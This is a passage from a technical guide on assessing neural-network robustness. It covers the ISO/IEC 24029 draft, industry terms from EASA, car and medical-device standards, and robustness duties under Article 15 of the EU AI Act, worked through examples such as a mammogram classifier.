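| Retirement | – | Carry out a final assessment |

The duty to set thresholds at inception is not strict, because a developer who has set none may define one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If that evaluation includes low-contrast scans, the developer can measure a drop of 4 points on a prototype and then choose a threshold of 5. That threshold is based on what the prototype can do and may have little relation to what patients need.

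### Top-down and bottom-up

The draft describes two processes for finding the perturbations to test. The top-down process starts with the intended domain and breaks it down into conditions. ISO/IEC's example is a self-driving vehicle, whose environment divides into weather, lighting and road conditions. For mammograms, the company might list the scanner model, the patient's position, contrast and noise.

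The bottom-up process starts with perturbations observed in real data. During development, pilot scans might show that the network mislabels masses next to the small metal clips that doctors leave in the breast to mark an earlier biopsy. If nobody had listed clips as a perturbation, the company would then have to add a threshold for them and justify it.

Working top-down can catch a problem before it harms anyone, but only if somebody thinks of it. A developer therefore also needs to work bottom-up, which reveals problems nobody foresaw, though only after the network has failed and someone has noticed. ISO/IEC recommends starting top-down at inception and describes the adjustments during development as typically bottom-up.

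Hospitals produce far more data once the network is in use, yet the draft doesn't mention the bottom-up process at that stage. Its rule about new thresholds also covers only risks found during design and development. If the company first hears about the clips from a hospital, it has to evaluate the risk, but the draft doesn't require it to set a threshold.

ISO/IEC also assigns particular measures to each process, but the assignment is hard to follow, and developers can safely ignore it. It lists performance drops and targeted tests as top-down, and separability, probability of violation and curvature as bottom-up. As the draft describes them, none of the three bottom-up measures starts from failures in the field. The probability of violation, for example, comes from sampling the input space with a simulation. The obvious way to measure the clip problem is a top-down measure, the performance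 drop between a set of scans without clips and a set with them.

### Two developers, one network

The organisation must set each pass/fail threshold in advance and base it on the task, the domain, the use case and its context, existing knowledge and good practice. ISO/IEC does not supply threshold values.

Imagine that two companies sell the same mammogram network to the same hospitals. The hospitals see 500 cancers a year, 100 of them on low-contrast scans.

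The first company bases its threshold on harm. The doctors it consults would accept at most 5 additional missed cancers a year, so it allows recall on low-contrast scans to fall by 5 points. The second company uses human performance instead. It finds that radiologists' recall falls by 8 points on such scans, so it allows the network the same drop. Both companies document their reasons, measure a drop of 4 points and declare the network robust.

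Both companies have followed the draft, but they have promised different things. If an update increases the drop to 6 points, only the first company has to withdraw its claim. A third company with a threshold of 3 points would have called the original network not robust. A hospital that sees only the word "robust" in a brochure learns that the drop was below some threshold, and the draft doesn't require the supplier to pass on the documentation that states that threshold.

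An assessor could challenge the second company's reasoning. If a hospital buys the network to catch cancers that radiologists miss, it needs the network most on the scans that radiologists find hard, so the radiologists' poor performance on those scans does little to justify poor performance by the network. The draft requires the threshold to suit the context, which gives the assessor grounds for this objection, but it gives no rule for deciding which justification is better.

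It also matters whether a threshold applies to the whole domain or to each part of it. The 4-point drop could be an average of 2 points for the three quarters of cancers in ordinary tissue and 10 points for the quarter in dense tissue. ISO/IEC permits developers to break the results down by region of the domain but doesn't require it. Developers who do so must justify the breakdown and evaluate each part against its own threshold. A developer who reports only the average therefore has less to justify and fewer thresholds to meet.

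### Whether the standard should supply values

The argument for leaving the values to users is that the same mistake has different consequences in different places. In a hospital where two radiologists also read every scan, they will catch many of the cancers that the network misses. Another hospital may let the network decide which scans no doctor will look at, and there every missed cancer means a delayed diagnosis. A 5-point limit might be stricter than necessary in the first hospital and dangerously lax in the second.

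A committee would also have to set a severity for each limit, because the network might lose 1 point when contrast falls by a tenth and 15 points when it falls by half.

The argument against is that buyers can't compare the results. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, complain that emerging regulations and standards give practitioners "vague robustness requirements" and no protocols they can apply directly. They propose a standard card for networks that process industrial time series, such as sensor readings. The card reports how the network performs in realistic stress tests. If the developer simulates the disturbance, the card also includes a curve showing how performance falls as severity increases. Their example is a network that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation process.

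Even Windmann and colleagues don't prescribe threshold values, and they describe fixing acceptance thresholds in advance as an ideal. Their curves suggest a better way to compare networks. If every supplier of mammogram networks had to report recall at the same few contrast levels, a hospital with a limit of 5 points and one with a limit of 8 could each see whether a network was good enough. A standard can therefore leave the threshold to the user and still make results comparable, provided someone fixes the test conditions. The Part 3 draft leaves both the threshold and the test conditions to the organisation.

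Hospitals can also help choose the threshold. ISO/IEC notes in Part 1 that the relevant stakeholders can approve the decision criteria after step 1, before testing begins.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

After the mammogram network has passed, the company may want to run it on a small computer inside the scanner. Developers often store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization converts the weights to a coarser format, such as 8-bit integers, which takes up a quarter of the space. In a simple version, the program rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

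$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w / s)$$

If weights are rounded to steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.34. Each error is at most half a step, but a network has millions of weights and the errors can add up. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) warn that rounding can make the network classify some inputs differently.

Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, converted four kinds of network for this task. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it falls when a network misses cancers. The figures are averages over three training runs.

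| Network | Accuracy before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0%, 66.5% | 66.9%, 63.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4%, 70.3% | 65.7%, 62.2% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5%, 68.5% | 65.1%, 51.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 71.7%, 65.3% | 61.3%, 23.7% |

A re-check based on accuracy would have shown almost no problem with Wide ResNet-50, although its F1 fell by nearly 14 points. The exact figures warrant caution because the short workshop paper reporting them gives the size of its test set as 384 images in some places and 704 in others, and the transformer's F1 varied enormously between runs.

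Hospitals often lack confirmed diagnoses to test with, so Kotla and Gomez also compared each network's outputs before and after conversion, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. The two versions of ResNet-50 disagreed strongly on 123 of 1,152 predictions. The converted network was right on 30% of these, compared with 71% of the rest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because with only two classes a changed label turns every right answer into a wrong one, but the number of disagreements is still a useful warning.

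Testing on clean inputs alone isn't enough. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (*Recti-Q*, 2026) converted networks for ordinary photographs by storing their weights in 4 bits. One small transformer's accuracy barely changed on clean photographs, from 79.9% to 78.9%, but fell from 39.5% to 33.8% on photographs with severely altered contrast. The drop caused by the altered contrast therefore grew from 40.4 to 45.1 percentage points. If the limit on this drop were 42 points, the network would pass before conversion and fail afterwards. The loss on altered contrast was the largest among the corruptions that *Recti-Q* singles out as most challenging, so it doesn't show what typically happens.

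A performance-drop threshold can also miss damage that affects all inputs equally. If conversion lowers the mammogram network's recall from 92% to 86% on normal scans and from 88% to 82% on low-contrast scans, the drop from normal to low-contrast scans is still 4 points and the network passes, but it now misses 6 more cancers in every 100. The company can detect this by comparing the new recall on low-contrast scans with the original 92% on normal scans, which gives a drop of 10 points.

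The draft only recommends re-checking the network after such a change, so a supplier can skip it without breaking a requirement of that clause. A hospital should therefore require the re-check in its contract and specify that it include low-contrast scans.

Developers may be able to spot vulnerable networks before converting them. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compares a network that withstands conversion with a brittle one. Before conversion, the sturdier network tended to cope better with blur, noise, rotation and similar changes. The comparison is preliminary, so a good result on such tests doesn't replace the re-check after conversion.

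### Monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement

During operation, ISO/IEC requires regular assessments with representative data and suggests that high-risk applications need them more often. But frequent assessments can be unreliable when the important cases are rare. The hospitals see 100 cancers a year on low-contrast scans, or about 8 a month. One more miss lowers monthly recall by about 12 points, so a monthly comparison with a 5-point threshold mostly measures chance.

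The hospitals can pool a year of diagnoses for the recall test and monitor the contrast of incoming scans every week. Measuring contrast requires no diagnosis, and it serves this stage's stated purpose of checking that the conditions of use still match those in which the network passed.

A network that keeps learning can get worse at what it used to do well. If a hospital replaces one of its scanners, the network may adapt to the new images and start making mistakes on scans from the older machines. The required test on both new and earlier data would reveal this.

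Re-evaluating a network on its original test scans can't show whether it still suits the hospital, because a network whose weights haven't changed will get the same score as it did five years ago. Testing it on new scans can show this, but the draft recommends, and does not require, collecting data that represent the current domain.

The final assessment at retirement is meant to help the designers of the replacement. If it records that biopsy clips caused errors, the designers can include clips in the top-down list from the start.

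### When a person takes over

When a system's robustness depends on handing difficult cases to a person, the assessment can focus on whether the system detects those cases, even if the network itself performs badly on them.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 mammograms come from a type of scanner new to the network, and the network would mislabel 20 of those 50. A detector flags 45 of the 50 for a radiologist. If the 5 it misses are typical, the network mislabels about 2 of them. The detector also flags 38 of the 950 ordinary scans, so the radiologist has 83 scans to read.

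The company needs separate limits for missed detections and false alarms, because a detector that flags every scan misses nothing but saves the radiologist no work. The draft has no decision rule for detectors.

The draft also defines this kind of detection too narrowly for many handovers. The definition covers only inputs "completely out of" the range of data the system was made for, such as a chest X-ray sent to the mammogram network by mistake. A low-contrast mammogram is not completely outside that range, so a detector that passes a test with chest X-rays may let it through. The company has to test the detector on the condition meant to trigger the handover.

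A simpler trigger may be enough for known weaknesses. ISO/IEC notes in Part 1 that a system can signal a problem when it encounters an input pattern that led to an error in testing. The company could send a radiologist every scan that shows a biopsy clip.

Even a perfect detector doesn't guarantee good care. If no radiologist works at weekends, a scan flagged on Friday evening waits until Monday. The radiologist may also find the flagged scans difficult. A hospital that relies on the handover should measure how long flagged scans wait and how many cancers the radiologist finds in them.

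## The terms in aviation, road vehicles, medicine and image recognition

ISO/IEC leaves the thresholds and test conditions for robustness to each organisation, so the industries that use neural networks have to supply the detail. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices had their own safety vocabularies before they used neural networks. Some of their terms mean the same as in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, but others are used there in a different sense.

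### Aviation

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions". The corresponding phrase in the ISO/IEC definition is "any circumstances". EASA's phrase is more useful because aviation guidance already explains it as the full environment that engineers assume for a system given its intended function, including emergencies. An aircraft maker and EASA can argue about whether volcanic ash is foreseeable on a given route, but they could not do so under the ISO/IEC wording because it covers every circumstance.

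EASA divides robustness in machine learning into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include rare situations, out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial cases and singular points, where a function stops behaving smoothly. The tank controller has a singular point wherever the pressure reading equals the water level, because its second hidden unit switches off there. A large network of such units has singular points wherever any unit switches on or off, far too many for a tester to check them all.

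EASA has two terms for operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) describes the conditions for the whole AI-based system. The operational design domain (ODD) describes those for the "AI/ML constituent", which is the model and the data processing it needs. For each parameter, such as visibility, the ODD gives a range and a distribution. A set of inputs can therefore depart from the ODD even if each input fits, a point that ISO/IEC leaves unclear in the Part 3 draft. For example, if the ODD of a speech recogniser specifies equal shares of men and women, a set of recordings in which 80% of the speakers are men departs from it.

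An edge case has a rare value for one ODD parameter, and a corner case has rare values for at least two. Suppose 2% of landings take place in fog and 3% on snowy runways. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.06% of landings, so a random sample of 5,000 landings would contain about three such cases. Developers therefore have to look for corner cases deliberately or simulate them.

EASA also uses the term "novelty" for an input that falls inside the ODD only because the developers left out a parameter. One example is the face in near darkness that meets all the face-capture requirements in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard.

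EASA's objectives call for three kinds of evidence:

- an analysis of whether training still produces a similar model when some of the training data change
- a check that the trained model's output stays steady under disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD
- a check of the model's robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for a camera

The applicant repeats the second and third checks after converting the model for the computer it will run on. The suggested test cases include adversarial ones for the original model but not for the converted model.

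EASA words all these objectives with "should", which in an ISO/IEC document would make them recommendations. In the concept paper, EASA expects meeting them to be necessary for approval. An engineer who reads "should" by ISO/IEC's rules could skip a check and have the application refused.

EASA's definitions may still change, so a citation should name the issue of the concept paper it refers to. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) then opened Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper to comments until 12 August 2026. This version adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers systems that can operate with no human present.

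Industry is writing its own document through two standards bodies, SAE International, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. It has been delayed several times. A first public version was due in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024). After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the two bodies' August 2025 presentation to the American aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude the two most critical of the five assurance levels for airborne systems.

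### Road vehicles

EASA adapted its definition of the ODD from SAE J3016, a standard on levels of driving automation, but changed what the term describes. In a car, the ODD covers the whole driving automation system. A car engineer who joins a drone project and asks for "the ODD" may expect a document about weather and location but receive one about image brightness.

The SAE/EUROCAE draft uses the terms in a third way. According to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, developers derive the ODD of the machine learning constituent from a "system ODD", which corresponds to EASA's OD.

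ISO 21448 deals with hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault, for instance when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Its term for a condition that sets off such behaviour is "triggering condition". ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a cut camera cable. ISO/IEC's definition of robustness covers both, so a car maker needs evidence on both kinds of hazard to support a claim of robustness in that sense.

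According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), ISO 21448 emphasises defining an operational design domain (ODD), detecting when the system has left it and falling back to safe behaviour. A car that detects dense fog and pulls over may therefore be safe even though its pedestrian detector hardly works in fog.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that needs less agreement than a full standard. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places ISO/PAS 8800 in a literature dominated by safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its use.

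In a safety case, a drop in performance matters only to the extent that it raises the risk. Suppose one detector's recall falls by 10 points in fog, but all the additional misses are pedestrians more than 100 metres away. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour can stop well before reaching them. Suppose another detector's recall falls by only 1 point, but all the additional misses are children close to the kerb. The second detector is more robust when robustness is measured by the drop in performance, but it is also more dangerous.

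### Medicine and image recognition

IEEE 2802 (2022) sets out terminology for evaluating the performance and safety of AI medical devices. The term "sensitivity" is especially confusing because doctors use it for what AI developers call recall, whereas Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard uses it for how much an output varies when the input changes. A hospital wants a cancer detector to have high sensitivity in the medical sense, but usually low sensitivity to noise in the ISO/IEC sense.

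"Validation" also has two meanings. EASA, like most AI developers, uses "validation data" for examples that help developers choose a model's settings. Makers of medical devices use "validation" for confirming that a finished device meets the requirements for its intended use. If a supplier reports 95% accuracy "on the validation images", a hospital may think this is the result of the final test. The figure is probably too high, because the developers picked the settings that worked best on those images.

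A medical device's intended use also partly defines its domain. For example, "adults undergoing colonoscopy" identifies the patients the device is for, but the developer still has to specify image attributes such as brightness and blur.

IEEE 3129 (2023) covers robustness testing of AI-based image recognition services. Customers of such a service usually send in pictures and receive labels, without access to the network's weights, which formal proofs and attacks like FGSM require. Their own evidence of robustness will therefore come from tests, and it may look weaker than a proof from a rival supplier even if the service is just as robust.

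DIN SPEC 92001-2, the German specification that separates adversarial from corruption robustness, applies to "AI modules", which Wang and colleagues equate with what other documents call AI components. Its term "corruption" is also misleading, because handling Austrian German would count as corruption robustness for a speech recogniser trained in Germany, even though nothing has corrupted the recordings.

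The term used for a disturbance can influence which method a developer chooses to assess it. Wang and colleagues associate adversarial robustness mainly with proofs and attack algorithms, and corruption robustness with benchmarks. A developer who classifies rotation as a corruption may therefore never search for the angle at which the network performs worst.

### Matching the terms

| Idea | ISO/IEC 24029 | EASA, Issue 02 | False friend or other name |
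|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs a network is meant to handle | Domain | Operational design domain (ODD) | EASA's "domain" is a branch of aviation, such as aerodromes |
| The conditions in which the whole system is meant to work | Domain of use | Operational domain (OD) | Car makers call this the ODD |
| A small input change moves the output only a little | Low sensitivity | Stability of the model | In medicine, "sensitivity" is recall |
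| Training on slightly different data gives a similar model | Low variation in cross-validation | Stability of the learning algorithm | Many papers use "algorithm" and "model" interchangeably |
| A specified change to an input | Perturbation | Perturbation, with no glossary entry | EASA also uses the word for changes to training data |
| A rare combination of conditions | Unusual condition inside the domain | Corner case | An "infeasible" corner case lies outside the ODD |

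In the third row, even the symbols are false friends. EASA defines the stability of a model by this formula:

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ limits the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to the output. Researchers who use epsilon-balls swap the two letters. Suppose an engineer proves that the tank controller's output changes by less than 0.2 when its inputs change by less than 0.1, and writes this as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Under EASA's formula, these values mean that the output must change by less than 0.1 when the inputs change by up to 0.2. The controller fails that test, because its output can change twice as much as its inputs.

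EASA calls data "out of distribution" when they differ from the training data, whereas ISO/IEC compares them with the intended domain. Telephone calls to the German speech recogniser trained on studio recordings are therefore out of distribution for EASA but in-domain for ISO/IEC.

EASA uses "adversarial" for test cases that don't come from the requirements but may affect how the constituent behaves. An odd shadow across a runway could be one, so these cases don't require an attacker. EASA calls deliberate attacks on the input "evasion" and gives the example of somebody projecting images onto a runway. A supplier that reports "adversarial testing" to an airline should say which of the two it tested.

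The definition of "resilience" also differs between documents. EASA defines it as continuing to operate while an error or fault is present. The translation service that goes down for ten minutes and then recovers can therefore be resilient under ISO/IEC's draft on systems resilience but not under EASA's definition.

### "Robust to poor visibility"

A requirement such as "the system shall be robust to poor visibility" could appear in any of these industries. The four-blank sentence turns it into three different claims, here with invented figures:

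- **Car camera:** The system detects 96% of pedestrians 50 metres away when visibility is 2 kilometres, and this share falls by no more than 4 percentage points when fog reduces visibility to any value down to 100 metres.
- **Runway detection:** The system locates the runway in 98% of images taken 1.5 kilometres away when visibility is 10 kilometres, and this share falls by no more than 1 percentage point at any visibility down to 3 kilometres.
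- **Endoscope:** The system marks 94% of polyps in clear images of the bowel, and this share falls by no more than 6 percentage points when blood, mucus or bubbles cover up to 25% of the image.

The car's range looks much more demanding than the aircraft's, but a short calculation shows otherwise. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. In even fog, with visibility $V$, the share of contrast that remains at distance $d$ is

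$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

In 100-metre visibility, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps $0.05^{0.5}$, or about 22%, of the original contrast. A runway 1.5 kilometres away also keeps about 22% when visibility is 3 kilometres, a condition that a driver would not normally call fog. In 100-metre visibility, the runway would keep almost no contrast.

The runway developer needs this conversion because the network receives only pixels. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes the process for a camera-based landing system. Engineers begin with the geometry of the approach and the standard runway markings, then refine them into an ODD at the level of the image. In the paper's example, a visibility range of 10 to 3 kilometres becomes a contrast range of about 64% to 22% of the original. If the engineers can't refine the ODD in this way or collect suitable images, they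 may have to revise the ODD of the whole system.

Aviation also uses runway visual range, the distance over which a pilot can see the runway's markings or lights. Lights are visible through fog from further away than painted markings are. The requirement should therefore specify which kind of visibility applies.

For the endoscope, the condition is the share of the image that something covers, since visibility in metres is meaningless there. Nobody can see a polyp covered by mucus, so the parties might count only polyps that are at least half in view. They also have to decide whether to count polyps or images. A system that marks a polyp in 5 of the 50 images where it appears has found the polyp but missed it in 90% of the images.

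### What each reader learns from the completed claim

The car camera's developer has to collect pictures of pedestrians at 50 metres in fog of various densities, with visibility down to 100 metres. The developer has to measure the visibility during each recording, because it's hard to work out from the pictures afterwards.

An assessor who knows that the pass mark is 92% can work out how many test pictures are enough. If the system detects 470 of 500 pedestrians at 100-metre visibility, it scores 94%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 91.9% to 96.1%, so the true detection rate could be below the pass mark. If it detects 940 of 1,000, the interval is about 92.5% to 95.5%, and the system passes because the whole interval is above 92%. The assessor would repeat the test at several visibilities, because the claim covers every visibility in the range.

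A car maker who buys the camera knows which conditions the claim covers. If its customers often drive in fog with visibility below 100 metres, it can ask for more tests or choose another supplier. The car maker would have had no reason to ask if the claim had only been "robust to poor visibility".

A regulator can judge whether 4 more missed pedestrians in every 100 are acceptable and decide what else to ask. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants to state the boundaries of the system's operational domain and what people should not use the system for. The completed claim gives a boundary of 100 metres but doesn't specify what the car does in thicker fog, at 80 metres. The regulator needs a second requirement to cover this, for example that the car detect the thicker fog and slow to 20 kilometres per hour within ten seconds.

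### Whether shared terms help

The argument for a shared vocabulary depends on three premises:

1. People who use the same terms read a claim in the same way.
2. People who read a claim in the same way design comparable tests.
3. Other people can reuse the evidence from comparable tests.

If all three are true, shared terms should save money on repeated tests and prevent some disputes.

Some evidence suggests that people adopt the same words. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a literature that has converged on a recognisable list of properties, including robustness. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, quote the ISO/IEC 24029 definition of robustness. They treat robustness, the ODD and explainability as the main requirements for bringing AI into safety-critical railway systems, where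 the industry doesn't yet use it.

But people can use the same word and understand it differently. Wang and colleagues analysed over 400 papers, including 15 standards, and concluded that the relationship between robustness, reliability and resilience is still not fully understood. Even the Alstom definition can be read in two ways. "Any circumstances" has no limit, while an ODD sets one, so a train operator could take a claim of robustness to apply in all circumstances or only within the ODD.

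Official bodies have tried to close such gaps. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a research project on approving machine learning, included a task to align the definitions in EASA's papers with those in ISO/IEC 24029. NIST publishes crosswalks, tables that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework with other documents. A crosswalk helps a reader find the corresponding passage, but the two passages may still differ. For example, NIST's definition of robustness refers to "a variety of circumstances", while ISO/IEC's refers to "any circumstances".

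The second premise is weaker. Werner (2025) points out in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* that EASA specifies certain properties of the OD and the ODD but gives developers no format or method for writing them. He therefore uses tables based on ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODD of automated road vehicles. This supports the case for shared terms, since a method from the road vehicle industry proved useful in aviation.

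Engineers can describe operating conditions differently even when they use the same term for the same task. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies such a framework to an airborne collision avoidance system, and the resulting ODD was more detailed than other ODDs for the same use.

Such differences affect how much an applicant must test. EASA expects an applicant to evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. An applicant who lists 5 parameters has 10 pairs to cover, while one who lists 12 has 66. Both can report that they covered every pair, even though the more careful applicant did more work.

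Common data categories would make such tests easier to compare. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes categories for the data a system can encounter in operation, and its approach contributes to the SAE/EUROCAE draft. The number of parameters an applicant should list depends on the system, so the paper cannot specify it.

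Evidence is easiest to reuse when the new conditions overlap with the old ones. Suppose an airport wants the runway system to work at visibilities down to 2 kilometres. The developer can reuse the results from 10 to 3 kilometres and add tests from 3 to 2, provided the approach and the camera stay the same. EASA lists adapting the OD or ODD among the challenges of reusing a model, so the developer has to check the adaptation first. Very little carries over from cars to aircraft. A fog simulator might, but a detection rate for pedestrians doesn't show how well a system detects runways.

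Supporters of shared terms mostly offer opinions about how much the terms help. When EUROCAE and SAE published a joint AI taxonomy for aviation, EUROCAE (2024) quoted David Alexander, SAE's senior director of standards, who called "talking the same language" an essential step. His support is unsurprising, since SAE publishes standards. The taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), has 25 pages and isn't intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. EASA's 2026 paper recommends common terminology to other authorities, but cites no measurements showing that it reduces disputes, makes tests cheaper or makes systems safer.

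To measure part of the benefit, researchers could give 60 assessors the same network and test data. A third would receive the requirement "robust to poor visibility", a third the completed claim in plain words, and a third the same claim with the standard terms and their definitions. The researchers would count how many assessors in each group reach the same verdict. The comparison between the last two groups would be the most informative, because the three completed claims above contain none of the specialised terms in the table. If assessors agree equally often in both groups, the benefit comes from stating the numbers and conditions, and the official vocabulary adds little.

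## Robustness as a legal requirement in the European Union

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes robustness a condition for selling some AI systems in the European Union. Article 15 requires it of high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a university place. The second covers AI in products that an outside body has to inspect under the existing product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

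The duty applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. A program that ranks applicants therefore has to comply eight months before the mammogram network does. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU's legislators postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

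Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness are a step toward such rules for aviation.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article's text, which has five paragraphs. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

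| Paragraph | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it up throughout the system's life |
| 2 | Commission | Encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring these levels |
| 3 | Provider | Declare the levels of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use |
| 4 | Provider | Make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and control feedback loops |
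| 5 | Provider | Make the system resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance |

None of the five contains a metric or a threshold, and the Act doesn't define robustness. If the mammogram network's recall falls from 92% to 88% on low-contrast scans, Article 15 doesn't specify whether 88% is appropriate. The ISO/IEC 24029 series doesn't set a threshold either.

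Paragraphs 1 and 4 also seem to require different things. Suppose the company could raise recall on those scans from 88% to 89% by running a second network on every scan, which would double the computing required. It can argue that 88% is already "appropriate", but "as resilient as possible" would oblige it to add the second network, because the improvement is possible. Article 8 narrows the gap by requiring providers to take account of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. On that reading, "possible" means what competent developers of such systems do in practice. No court has confirmed this, since the duty doesn't apply yet.

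Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to also include the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. This goes further than the Part 3 draft, which doesn't require suppliers to show customers their thresholds. However, a provider could still write "tested for robustness to low contrast, drop below threshold" and leave the buyer to ask for the numbers.

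### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults inside the system or in its environment, particularly those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. A worn detector plate in a mammography machine is a fault inside the system, while a nurse who enters the wrong age for a patient causes an error from outside. The paragraph allows robustness to be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans, so the network itself does not have to handle every case.

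Recital 75 explains the purpose of the robustness requirement. Recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the list of causes and describes a system that safely interrupts its operation when it detects an anomaly or leaves predetermined boundaries. For example, a mammogram system could refuse scans below a set contrast and send them to a radiologist.

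The recital addresses "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" rather than a score. Suppose two networks both lose 4 points of recall on low-contrast scans, but one flags most of the scans it gets wrong as doubtful. They are equally robust under a performance-drop test, but by the recital's reasoning the network that flags doubtful scans is better, because a doctor will look at them.

A feedback loop arises when a system that keeps learning produces biased outputs that shape its future inputs. Suppose a program selects job applicants and learns from how they perform. Applicants trained at home and abroad are equally good, and 90% of those selected from each group do well. In the first year, the program happens to pick 60 people trained at home and 40 trained abroad, so 54 of the successes trained at home and 36 abroad. If the program then selects applicants who resemble past successes,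 it will again favour those trained at home, although the success rate is the same in both groups.

The developer can break the loop by training the program on success rates instead of counts, or by having the employer interview some applicants at random. A test for a drop in performance won't reveal the problem, because no outside condition has changed. The Part 3 draft requires learning networks to be tested on both new and earlier data, but this will help only if some of the earlier data predate the loop.

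### How a standard creates a presumption

Providers can comply with Article 15 in any way they like, but they then have to show that their own method is good enough. A harmonised standard offers a shortcut in three steps:

1. The Commission asks recognised European standards bodies to write a standard. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for the AI Act in May 2023.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and the national bodies comment and vote.
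3. The Commission checks the result and cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the third step has legal effect. From then on, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to conform with the law. In its revised request, the European Commission limits this presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that a conforming system fails in practice.

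Providers of some remote biometric systems may assess the systems themselves if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they must involve an outside body in the assessment.

The first standard to complete all three steps was EN 18286, on quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for the processes of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its application date as 14 October 2026. The presumption concerns Article 17 of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

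Article 17 requires the mammogram company to have procedures that determine who tests the network, when, and who signs the results. The company could run an exemplary system, test low-contrast scans on schedule, and still record a 20-point drop every time. A presumption of conformity with Article 17 would not help it show that this drop is acceptable under Article 15.

### Where the robustness standard stands

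The requirements on robustness belong to a different project, the prEN 18229 series on AI trustworthiness ("pr" marks a draft). Earlier plans included a joint part on accuracy and robustness. Under the current titles, Part 2 covers transparency and Part 4 covers accuracy, so it is unclear where the robustness requirements will appear. A contract drafted under the old plan that cites "prEN 18229-2" for robustness now refers to the part on transparency. Citing the full title and date as well as the number would make clear which text is meant.

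If a standard covered accuracy and robustness in separate parts, both parts would have to use the same measure on the same task. A claim about robustness needs a starting value, which is normally an accuracy figure. If a provider could report overall accuracy under one part but had to report the drop in recall under the other, a buyer could not combine the two results.

The standards are also late. They were due on 30 April 2025, and Tamponi and colleagues later expected them by early 2026. If they don't arrive or aren't good enough, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity.

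Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series can't fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the European edition, which Tamponi and colleagues call a "harmonised standard", but adoption is not the same as citation in the Official Journal. Part 1 is also a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a system could conform to.

### Attacks under a different heading

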